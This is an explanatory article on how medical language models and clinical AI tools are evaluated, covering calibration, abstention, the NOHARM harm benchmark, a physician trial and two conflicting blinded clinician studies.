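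The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.272 on the type of hallucination and 0.347 on the level of risk, on an index where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete agreement. GPT-4o's timeline for a man with bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth left out a stomach bypass operation from six years earlier. One annotator called this a crucial omission, a second objected to the treatment of two earlier visits, and a third objected to the timing of the findings. The reported rates therefore include omissions like this one as well as invented facts.

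The study's later physician audits attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge. If that holds more widely, adding medical facts to a model would not fix most of these errors. In a survey of 70 clinicians, 91.8% reported encountering a medical hallucination, but that figure doesn't show how often hallucinations occur.

### Calibration results from 2026

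In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
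| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but one of the worst calibrated, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty, which a single figure for all of medicine would hide. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for skin diseases and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of the smaller values are noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions.

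Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, but underconfidence can produce the same figure. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), gpt-4.1-nano answered 93.5% of 108 fairly easy clinical questions correctly but stated an average confidence of only 78.4%, and its ECE was 0.151. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.876.

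The same small model had an AUROC of only 0.582 on MetaMedQA. Its average confidence there was 79.7%, almost the same as on the easy questions, although its accuracy was 37 points lower. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) also found this pattern outside medicine: models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A hospital that checks a tool's calibration on routine questions could therefore badly misjudge how far to trust its confidence in difficult cases, where doctors are more likely to want help.

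There is much less evidence about the calibration of specialised medical models. Warner and colleagues tested recent medical models on a set of benchmarks that includes MetaMedQA, and these models generally beat their general-purpose counterparts. But a win rate across many benchmarks can't show whether the medical models more often respond "I don't know" to questions they can't answer.

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Meditron-7B gave no recognisable answer to 22.8% of MedQA questions, 22.4% of MedMCQA questions and 99.0% of PubMedQA questions. Its developers had never trained this version to follow instructions, and it couldn't keep to the required format. A scoring program that counted these failures as "I don't know" would wrongly make the model look extremely cautious.

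### Abstaining and asking again

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get models to abstain from answering medical multiple-choice questions. Even very accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than altering the questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. But an explicit option may not be enough, since GPT-6 Sol had one on every MetaMedQA question and rarely used it.

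Another approach is to ask the same question several times and use the level of agreement as the confidence. If eight of ten replies name the same drug, the confidence is 80%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of general models, cites work in which GPT-3's confidence, measured this way, was better calibrated than an older type of language model's. The method might also help in medicine, because the GPT models in Kim and colleagues' gene tests often changed their answers between runs, and repeated asking would expose that instability. It wouldn't expose a wrong dose that the model has learned firmly, because the model would give the same dose every time.

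Developers can also correct a model's confidence afterwards. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw scores for the options by a number chosen using practice questions, which can reduce overconfidence. The order of the options stays the same, so this doesn't fix any wrong answers.

### The cost of caution

A tool that answers only when its confidence is high makes fewer errors, but it also withholds answers that would have been right. The rough counts below are calculated from the percentages Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho reported for DiagnosisArena, a set of 915 difficult published cases with four possible diagnoses each.

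| System and rule | Cases answered | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answers everything | 915 | 754 | 161 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, only at 90% confidence or more | 651 | 593 | 58 | 161 |
| Jev, answers everything | 915 | 547 | 368 | 0 |
| Jev, only at 90% confidence or more | 158 | 120 | 38 | 427 |

The 90% rule removes 103 of GPT-6 Sol's 161 errors but leaves doctors to work out 264 cases without the model's help. The rule is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 2.6 times (264 ÷ 103) as much harm as a withheld one. The ratio is surely much higher for a wrong diagnosis that delays cancer treatment, but it may not be for a question about which vitamin is in oranges.

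If a model's confidence were perfectly calibrated and an error did k times as much harm as a withheld answer, the best rule would be to answer only when the confidence is above 1 − 1/k. That threshold is 90% when k is 10 and 50% when k is 2. With an overconfident model, this rule would let many wrong answers through. On MetaMedQA, for example, GPT-6 Sol's answers with a confidence between 80% and 90% were right only 41.1% of the time.

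A better-calibrated tool isn't necessarily more useful. Jev's expected calibration error on MetaMedQA was less than half of GPT-6 Sol's, but when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the most confident half or so of each system's answers, both were about 94% accurate. GPT-6 Sol was more accurate overall, which made up for its poorer confidence estimates.

The cautious version of Jev looks better on DiagnosisArena if only errors are counted, with 38 wrong answers against 58, but it answered only about one case in six. Clinical AI tools also differ in how often they answer, and UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the questions in one clinician study. A fair comparison has to report how many questions each tool answered and, where possible, their results on the questions they all answered.

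## Measuring potential harm in advice on real consultations

A tool that doesn't refuse a question can still leave a necessary test out of an otherwise sensible answer. Multiple-choice questions rarely reveal such gaps because each has one right option, whereas a doctor's plan for a patient usually has several parts. The NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) benchmark scores whole plans, including what they leave out. It is part of the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* from ARISE, a Stanford–Harvard network of clinicians and data scientists who test medical AI. ARISE released NOHARM in December 2025 and a thoroughly revised version in July 2026. The results below come from the July version unless stated otherwise.

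### From consultations to test cases

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a generalist sends a specialist a question about a patient and the specialist reads the patient's records and replies without seeing the patient. The researchers started with 16,399 consultations and kept 4,356 recent ones that had a reply. Three physicians picked 149 with enough detail to be useful. Specialists reviewed these, and a single objection was enough to reject a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, neurology and dermatology.

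Each case is a question that a working doctor couldn't answer alone, which makes the set more realistic than an exam. But the physicians changed details such as ages and laboratory values to protect the patients' privacy, and the reviewers made small corrections or additions to 61% of the cases. The patients were outpatients whose problems were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to emergencies or hospital wards.

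The researchers then made 1,000 reworded versions, an average of ten per case. With the originals, that makes 1,100 tasks.

### The list of possible actions

To build the answer key, the researchers asked eight general-purpose models for both good and bad suggestions on every case, and got 17,278. They merged those that meant the same thing, such as two ways of ordering an HIV test, which left 4,249 distinct actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's scores, giving 12,747 ratings. At least two of the three were usually specialists in the field.

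The physicians used a nine-point scale that combines a RAND/UCLA scale for how appropriate an action is with a World Health Organization scale for how severe a harm is. Low scores are for inappropriate actions that could harm the patient if carried out, middle scores are for actions of uncertain value, and high scores are for appropriate actions whose omission could harm the patient. For a simple urinary tract infection, for example, a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate, while an opioid or a trip to the emergency department is not. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost.

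On actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three raters' scores fell within the permitted range 95.5% of the time. The raters agreed well on whether to do something, but the range is fairly wide. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, although only an 8 or 9 means that leaving the action out would cause at least moderate harm. In the December scoring, the researchers allowed for this by treating an error as severe only if all the raters did.

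The way the list was built may also slightly favour language models over doctors. If a specialist would think of a useful action that none of the eight models suggested, that action may be missing from the list, and a doctor who recommends it would get no credit.

### Scoring an answer

A system reads the case and writes a plan in its own words. Several LLM judges then compare the plan with the list of possible actions and decide which ones the plan recommends. Physicians rated the possible actions, and the judges applied those ratings to the answers, although *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes the answers themselves as rated by physicians.

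The main score is a severity-weighted F1. An ordinary F1 counts every action equally, whereas this one gives more weight to actions that could do more harm. In outline, let

- A be the total weight of the appropriate actions in the plan,
- B the total weight of the inappropriate actions in the plan, and
- C the total weight of the appropriate actions missing from it.

Then

precision = A / (A + B)

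recall = A / (A + C)

The F1 combines these two with the usual formula. B measures errors of commission, and C measures errors of omission. The weights are 1, 3, 24 and 72, rising with severity. The researchers tried many sets of weights and chose the smallest weights at which switching to a neighbouring set barely changed the ranking of the models. The ranking therefore depends little on the exact weights, but the scores vary with them.

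In an invented case, a 62-year-old woman has iron-deficiency anaemia and no obvious bleeding. Her doctor asks a haematologist what to do, and mentions that she also has a sore knee. At her age, slow bleeding from bowel cancer could be the cause, so she needs a colonoscopy. The example uses weights of 3 for mild harm, 24 for moderate harm and 72 for severe harm.

| Action | Correct decision | Weight | In the model's plan? |
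|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Recommend | 72 | No |
| Iron tablets | Recommend | 24 | Yes |
| Repeat blood count in a month | Recommend | 3 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen for the knee | Avoid, as it can cause bleeding | 24 | Yes |

The plan includes appropriate actions worth 24 + 3 = 27, so its precision is 27 / (27 + 24), or 53%, and its recall is 27 / (27 + 72), or 27%. The F1 is 36%. Without weights, precision, recall and F1 would all be 67%, because the plan includes two of the three appropriate actions and one wrong action.

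Removing the ibuprofen would raise the weighted F1 only to 43%, while adding the colonoscopy and leaving the ibuprofen in would raise it to 89%. This difference reflects the medical stakes reasonably well, since a missed cancer is worse than a week of the wrong painkiller, but it also means that a system can raise its score a lot by suggesting more tests and treatments. If the plan with both the colonoscopy and the ibuprofen also included ten mildly inappropriate tests or treatments, its F1 would still be 79%, although the doctor would have to find the colonoscopy among 14 suggestions.

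The researchers found this problem in their own data, where longer answers had higher recall. They added a penalty for length beyond 1,573 characters (roughly 250 words), but recall still rose with length after the correction, so a system that writes long answers may keep some advantage.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

A second measure, which is easier to interpret, is the share of cases in which the advice contains at least one error, of either kind, that could cause severe harm. The plan for the woman with anaemia would count because it leaves out the colonoscopy. These are some of the rates Klaus and MacCarthy list for 20 models and four clinical AI tools.

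| System | Type | Potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA | Clinical AI tool | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask | Clinical AI tool | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical AI tool | 5.1% |
| Glass Health | Clinical AI tool | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General-purpose | 13.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | Specialised medical | 14.4% |
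| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 15.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | General-purpose | 20.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Specialised medical | 21.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | General-purpose | 24.6% |

For comparison, the researchers also scored a plan that only reassures the patient and recommends no test or treatment. This plan had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, according to *Independent benchmark* (2026), a post by AMBOSS, the maker of LiSA. Even the worst model was therefore safer than doing nothing, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist.

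Almost all the errors in a plan that does nothing are omissions, so its 37% rate implies that only about 37% of the cases can contain an action that would be severely harmful to leave out. Across all the systems, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. If the share was 80% for Llama 4 Maverick, it left out a crucial action in about 20% of all cases, or roughly half of those that had one. The same calculation gives about 6% for LiSA.

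Omissions greatly outnumbered harmful recommendations for nearly every model, and they made up a larger share of the weaker models' severe errors than of the stronger models'. This agrees with Hager and colleagues' older study of hospital records, in which the models often skipped examinations and scans. Doctors who check AI advice by reading it will find a missing test harder to catch than a wrong drug, because they have to think of the test themselves.

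These are rates of potential harm, since no patient received the advice. An omission counts as harmful on the assumption that nobody else supplies the missing action, but a generalist who asks about anaemia may already have booked a colonoscopy. The rates also don't apply directly to patients who consult a chatbot, because NOHARM's questions came from doctors, who had already chosen the relevant facts. Klaus and MacCarthy argue that the danger is greater for patients, which is plausible because they are less able to recognise bad advice, but the benchmark can't measure how much greater it is.

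Exam scores are a poor guide to these rates. The best scores on MedQA rose quickly to near the maximum as new models came out, while the best scores on NOHARM rose only modestly. Across all the models, those with higher scores on other benchmarks tended to cause less potential harm. Within the better half, however, general ability had almost no connection with the rate of severe harm. Correlations weaken when the models compared are similar, but some individual results also suggest that the connection is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower rate than the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.5.

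### Medical training and retrieval

Vendors often describe clinical AI tools as specialised, which could refer to medical training or to retrieval from medical sources. The four tools in NOHARM all use retrieval. The two MedGemma models, which Google trained further on medical data, answered without retrieval, so they help to separate the effect of medical training from that of retrieval.

The results favour retrieval, as each of the four tools had a lower rate of severe harm than any of the 20 models. MedGemma 27B's rate was more than two and a half times that of Glass Health, which had the highest rate of the four tools. Five general-purpose models did better than MedGemma 27B and 13 did worse.

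MedGemma 27B did rather well for its size. Its rate was close to those of several much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 14.8% and DeepSeek R1 at 15.4%, and the gaps are too small to interpret. The margin of error for MedGemma's rate would be about 2 percentage points either way if all 1,100 tasks were independent, and about 7 if there were only 100 independent cases. The true margin is somewhere in between, because errors tend to occur together in versions of the same case. The researchers accounted for this by resampling whole cases in their bootstrap.

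The list also doesn't include Gemma 3, MedGemma's base model, so it can't show how the medical training affected the rate. MedGemma 1.5 4B's higher rate of 21.4% could be due to its smaller size or the difference in version.

The evidence that retrieval makes advice safer is also incomplete, because a clinical AI tool combines a language model, a search system, a collection of sources and a set of instructions, and any of these could account for its lower rate. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), by Doximity's chief medical officer, attributes part of Doximity Ask's performance to practising physicians who review its answers and whose edits feed into later ones. The clearest test would give one model the same cases with and without retrieval. Until someone publishes that comparison, NOHARM is good evidence that these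 products give safer advice than general-purpose models on this kind of question, but weaker evidence about why they do.

Combining models also improved on general-purpose models working alone. The researchers had a model review its own answer, passed one model's answer to another for revision, and combined answers that several models had written separately. GPT-5.5 wrote the final version in the three best combinations. This may work because a reviewing model can catch omissions, which make up most of the severe errors on this benchmark.

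### Reworded cases

The researchers used the 1,000 reworded versions to test how reliable models' clinical decisions were. For each case, they compared a model's lowest F1 across several versions with its usual score. Every model they tested this way had a lower worst-case score than usual, and the drop grew as they included more versions. Weaker models' scores fell by a larger proportion.

The method itself produces part of this drop. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 85% on three versions of a case. Its average is 85% and its lowest score is 80%, but if its answers vary from one run to the next, it might have produced the same scores on three identical copies. The lowest of several varying scores is always below their average, and it tends to fall as more are added. The decline therefore reflects both sensitivity to wording and random variation between runs. The cause makes little difference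 to a patient, since the advice depends on luck either way. But the decline isn't directly comparable with the losses Vishwanath and colleagues measured with distracting sentences, because those were drops in average accuracy.

### The trial with 101 physicians

Few doctors would follow a model's plan without reading it, so the researchers also ran a randomised trial. They recruited 101 generalist physicians licensed in the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

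- In the conventional condition, they worked without AI, using ordinary sources such as websites and reference works.
- In the AI-assisted condition, they could consult a chat assistant that ran on GPT-5.4.
- In the third condition, they could use any resource they liked.

This is a crossover design, in which every physician works under all the conditions. It compares each physician with themselves, so a group of unusually good doctors can't distort the result. The researchers also varied the order of the conditions, because otherwise practice or tiredness might favour one of them. The physicians wrote 606 plans, 202 for each condition, which were scored using the same severity-weighted F1 measure as the models' plans.

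AI assistance improved the physicians' scores compared with conventional resources. This randomised comparison is the strongest evidence in NOHARM that access to a model can improve a doctor's plan. NOHARM also compared plans by whether the physician had actually used AI. That comparison is weaker because physicians who choose to consult a model may differ from those who don't, or may consult one mainly on cases they find difficult.

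The physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone, partly because they often left out the assistant's valuable suggestions. The researchers looked at 230 cases in which one of 75 physicians had consulted the assistant, and identified important actions that only the physician or only the assistant had recommended. The physicians also included some actions that the assistant had missed. The researchers calculated that if the physicians had adopted the assistant's good suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the assistant's.

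That calculation is optimistic because it uses the answer key to pick out the good suggestions. A physician has no key and must judge which suggestions are wrong. GPT-5.4's advice on its own could have caused severe harm in 9.8% of cases, and a physician who accepted all of it would have copied those errors.

An action missing from a physician's plan may also be weaker evidence of an oversight than one missing from a model's plan. Doctors write briefly, and one might leave out a repeat blood test that she would order anyway. She might also have considered an action and rejected it for a good reason, such as the burden of another test on a frail patient. The score counts both cases the same as forgetting. Models write longer plans, which tend to have higher recall, so some of their lead over the physicians may come from writing more down.

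When physicians used the assistant, they sent a median of one message per case. Those who sent more messages didn't score higher (correlation −0.07, P = 0.28), so longer conversations don't seem to be the solution. A checklist that requires physicians to accept or reject each of the assistant's suggestions might work better, but the trial didn't test one. It also didn't assign anyone to a specialised medical model or a particular clinical AI tool, so it can't show whether those would have helped more than GPT-5.4.

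### How the December version differed

The December version covered 31 models, and the worst gave potentially severely harmful advice in 22.2% of cases. The ranking had changed considerably since July, when LiSA's rate of severe errors was less than a third of the best general-purpose model's. In December, according to the trade news site PPC Land, the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among single models with 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases, followed by LiSA with 11.9, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 13.1 and GPT-5 with 14.5.

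These figures don't show how much LiSA improved. The December figures count errors, and a single case can contain several, while the July figures count cases with at least one error. The researchers also changed the main score, and both LiSA and the models it competed with had newer versions by July. OpenEvidence and Doximity Ask weren't in the December version. The researchers had approached seven companies, but only AMBOSS and Glass Health could provide automated access and agreed to take part.

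The old main score combined safety, completeness and restraint. Restraint was the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value, so a model could raise it by recommending less. Safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. Models with very low restraint suggested harmful things, and those with very high restraint left out things that patients needed.

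In December, OpenAI's models were among the most restrained and had lower median safety than the others. When the researchers told GPT-5 to maximise benefit, it became less restrained and safer, but the same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. By July, the general-purpose models with the lowest rates of severe harm were all from OpenAI. This may be because the newer versions recommend more than GPT-5 did, although the change in scoring could also have helped them.

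The December version also compared the models with ten internal medicine physicians, who answered 30 of the cases using conventional resources but no AI. The best models gave safer advice than the physicians. But the comparison didn't test doctors and models working together, which the July trial did.

### Company claims about the scores

Companies soon used NOHARM in their marketing. Two weeks after the revised version came out, AMBOSS announced that LiSA had ranked first, with a severity-weighted F1 of 86.15%. Doximity had already published a post titled *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (Mullie, 2026). Doximity Ask's rate of severe harm was 0.3 percentage points lower than OpenEvidence's, or about three tasks in 1,100, and Klaus and MacCarthy report that the study found no statistically significant differences among the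 four tools. In October, Doximity published a new version of the post, in which Phull compares its product only with general-purpose models. The July results support that comparison much better than the one with OpenEvidence. LiSA had the lowest rate of severe harm, but the results don't show that it is safer than the other three tools.

In November 2026 the medical publisher Medscape reported a higher score still. Its press release on PMLiVE, *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, gives 88.6% for a model called Clarus and 86.2% for the best competitor with a published score. The release includes no confidence intervals, so the 2.4-point lead may be due to chance. The benchmark's data were also public by then, so developers could adjust a system to the cases, whether or not Medscape did.

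Medscape describes Clarus as one of its underlying models, but doctors use a product built on such models. The difference between model and product matters for the other tools too. ARISE tests systems automatically, using a program that sends each case with standard instructions and allows up to 300 seconds for the reply. A doctor types a question into a website or an app between patients. The product may have different instructions, shorter answers or a faster model, so its advice could be worse than it was in the automated test.

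## Two blinded clinician studies with opposite results

In NOHARM, the four clinical AI tools gave safer advice than every general-purpose model tested. In June 2026, two other teams had answers rated by doctors who didn't know which system had written them, and got opposite results. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, reported that three general-purpose models beat two clinical AI tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. About two weeks later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported that OpenEvidence beat three general-purpose models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was included in both comparisons, got the highest ratings from doctors in the first and was well behind OpenEvidence in the second.

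### The two clinical AI tools

OpenEvidence retrieves medical papers and guidelines and writes an answer that cites them. It is free for verified clinicians in the United States and makes money from advertising. More than 950,000 American clinicians asked it 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a post on the French-language site iamedicale about a study in *JAMA*. UpToDate Expert AI belongs to Wolters Kluwer Health, which publishes the medical reference work UpToDate. An individual subscription that includes the AI tool costs about $699 a year.

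Neither company has published which language model its tool contains or how it trained that model, so both studies compare whole products, as NOHARM does. The general-purpose models could also search the web in both studies, so neither study compares a system with retrieval to one without it.

### Exam questions and HealthBench

Vishwanath and Alyakin also led the study of distracting sentences in exam questions. For the new study, their team at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench conversations and 100 questions from hospital clinicians. The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

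| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Hospital queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude answered 451 questions correctly and OpenEvidence 448, which is effectively a tie. Gemini answered 487, a real lead, although it may have been trained on some of the questions. The general-purpose models were also tested later, which favoured them. The NYU team put the MedQA and HealthBench questions to the clinical tools between September and November 2025. When it revised the paper, it switched to newer general-purpose models and tested them in February 2026, but it seems to have kept the clinical tools' old answers on both tests.

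HealthBench comes from OpenAI, which released it in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic conversations between a language model and a member of the public or a health professional, and the system under test has to reply to the last message. Physicians wrote marking criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a number of points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. An LLM judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is

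points earned / maximum possible points

In an invented case, a woman writes that her father's speech has been slurred for an hour. A reply earns 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 5 for asking exactly when the slurring started and 3 for plain language, and loses 9 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A plainly worded reply that tells her to call an ambulance but doesn't ask when the slurring started scores 13 out of 18, or 72%. If it also suggests waiting until morning, it scores 4 out of 18, or 22%.

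The criteria can also reward style. In Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence describes a case where its tool scored 20% worse because its reply lacked a particular email header. A tool for looking up evidence has little reason to write email headers, so a low HealthBench score doesn't necessarily mean bad medical advice.

The NYU team first used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as the judge. After a reviewer objected, the team switched to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the three general-purpose models in the test, so each helped mark its own answers, though the other two could outvote it.

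GPT-5.2 led HealthBench by almost 9 points, but Gemini beat it on the other two tests. This could mean that OpenAI's criteria suit OpenAI's models, or that GPT-5.2 is better at this kind of conversation. OpenAI's involvement can't fully explain why the clinical tools scored lower, because they were also more than 14 points behind Claude.

### Questions from NYU's clinicians

The reviewers had also criticised the lack of physician ratings, so Vishwanath and colleagues took 100 questions that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine care. They collected answers from the five systems and from Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results. Twelve physicians rated the answers, three for each one, giving 1,800 ratings in total. Each rating included scores from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, avoidance of harm and clarity for clinicians.

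The three general-purpose models averaged 3.52 to 3.62 and the two clinical tools 3.17 to 3.24. The only statistically significant differences were between the general-purpose models and the other three systems. The clinical tools, which companies sell as safer than general chatbots, did no better than Google's free summary.

OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, averaging 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its problem was communication, not knowledge. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general-purpose models' overall scores but still below them.

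UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the questions, which may explain much of its low score. If the averages include refusals, and the raters gave each refusal the lowest mark on every criterion, its remaining answers averaged about 3.7, slightly above Gemini. This is an extreme assumption, because a refusal is rarely dangerous.

The physicians could also mark an answer as harmful or as containing a hallucination. The researchers detected no difference between the six systems in either harm (P = 0.55) or hallucination (P = 0.42). But with 100 questions, a test would usually miss a real difference if, for example, 2% of one system's answers were harmful and 6% of another's.

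The raters' comments suggest there may have been differences. The researchers sorted 101 comments on low-scoring answers by type of error. Twelve concerned safety-critical information missing from OpenEvidence's answers, compared with two to four for each general-purpose model. Another 13 described OpenEvidence's answers as disorganised or hard to follow. Four mentioned factual errors in OpenEvidence's answers, about as many as for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Comments were optional, several could concern the same answer, and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so the counts are weak evidence. They also fit poorly with OpenEvidence's low rate of severe harm on NOHARM, where most severe errors were omissions.

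### Questions from OpenEvidence's users

Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. The company supplied 100 from each of 36 specialties, and Claude Opus 4.6 reworded them slightly to protect privacy. Raters assessed answers to 620 of the 3,600 questions. One was about what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, and another was about whether a common antifungal drug is safe in pregnancy.

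The raters were 149 practising physicians in 36 states, each of whom received questions from their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, in the same layout and without the systems' names, and made 1,156 comparisons in all. For each pair they chose the better answer, or called the two about equal, on five dimensions:

- accuracy
- clinical utility, meaning how useful the answer is for good care
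- source quality
- verifiability, meaning how easy the answer is to check
- completeness

The median time per comparison was 127 seconds, which is enough for a specialist to notice a familiar mistake while reading two answers, but hardly enough to look anything up.

The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 40.3%. The win difference of 30.3 percentage points (45.0 − 14.7) doesn't mean that OpenEvidence made 30% fewer errors, because both answers in a pair can be correct, with one slightly more precise, or both can be wrong.

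Feng and colleagues gave each system a single score by averaging its win differences against the other three. These results come from raters who saw the answers without citations.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
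| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence led on every dimension (p < 0.001), but many of the preferences were mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only the answers that raters called "much better", OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points.

OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, although these raters couldn't see the citations and had to judge the sources from the guidelines and papers mentioned in the text. A third of the physicians did see the citations, and among them OpenEvidence's win difference on source quality was 59.3 points. Feng and colleagues treated these results as secondary because physicians could have recognised which system wrote an answer from its citation style.

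A separate study suggests that OpenEvidence's references are real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as invented. They didn't check whether the references supported the answers, which matters more to a doctor deciding what to prescribe.

### Agreement between the raters

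A simple percentage can be a misleading measure of inter-rater agreement because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors judge 100 answers. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts, so they agree on 92%. But each accepts 94 of the 100, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%. Kappa is therefore only 0.29.

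The NYU team used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two raters. Alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, which is low, although two ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time. Judging by the averages, most scores were probably 3 or 4, so being within one point is weak evidence of agreement.

The team also grouped the scores into acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2) and calculated PABAK, a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at one half. PABAK was between 0.55 and 0.83, and it was 0.86 for harm and 0.95 for hallucination. The last two values correspond to raw agreement of 93% and 97.5%. They are high mainly because harm and hallucination were rare, so two raters who never reported either would agree every time.

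In Feng and colleagues' study, two raters' preferences were within one step of each other on the five-step scale 74.1% to 76.9% of the time. Random choices would be that close 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the higher values "moderate to high", which overstates the agreement.

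Individual judgements were therefore unreliable in both studies, but averages over hundreds of them can still be fairly stable. Each of the 12 NYU raters scored the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Their rankings of the six systems agreed well, with a Kendall's W of 0.651 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Averaging removes random disagreement but not a preference that most raters share, such as one for well-written answers.

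### Differences in design

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the queries | NYU Langone's private GPT | OpenEvidence |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Physician raters | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Type of rating | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
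| Access to the clinical tools | Web page | Programming interface |
| Answer length | Not matched | Not matched, but analysed |
| Dimensions found only here | Clarity, avoidance of harm | Clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |

Each team took its questions from a product on the side that won in its study. Doctors learn which tool suits which question, so OpenEvidence's users probably send it questions it answers well, and users of a hospital's GPT probably do the same. OpenEvidence can also adjust its product to its users' questions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their results.

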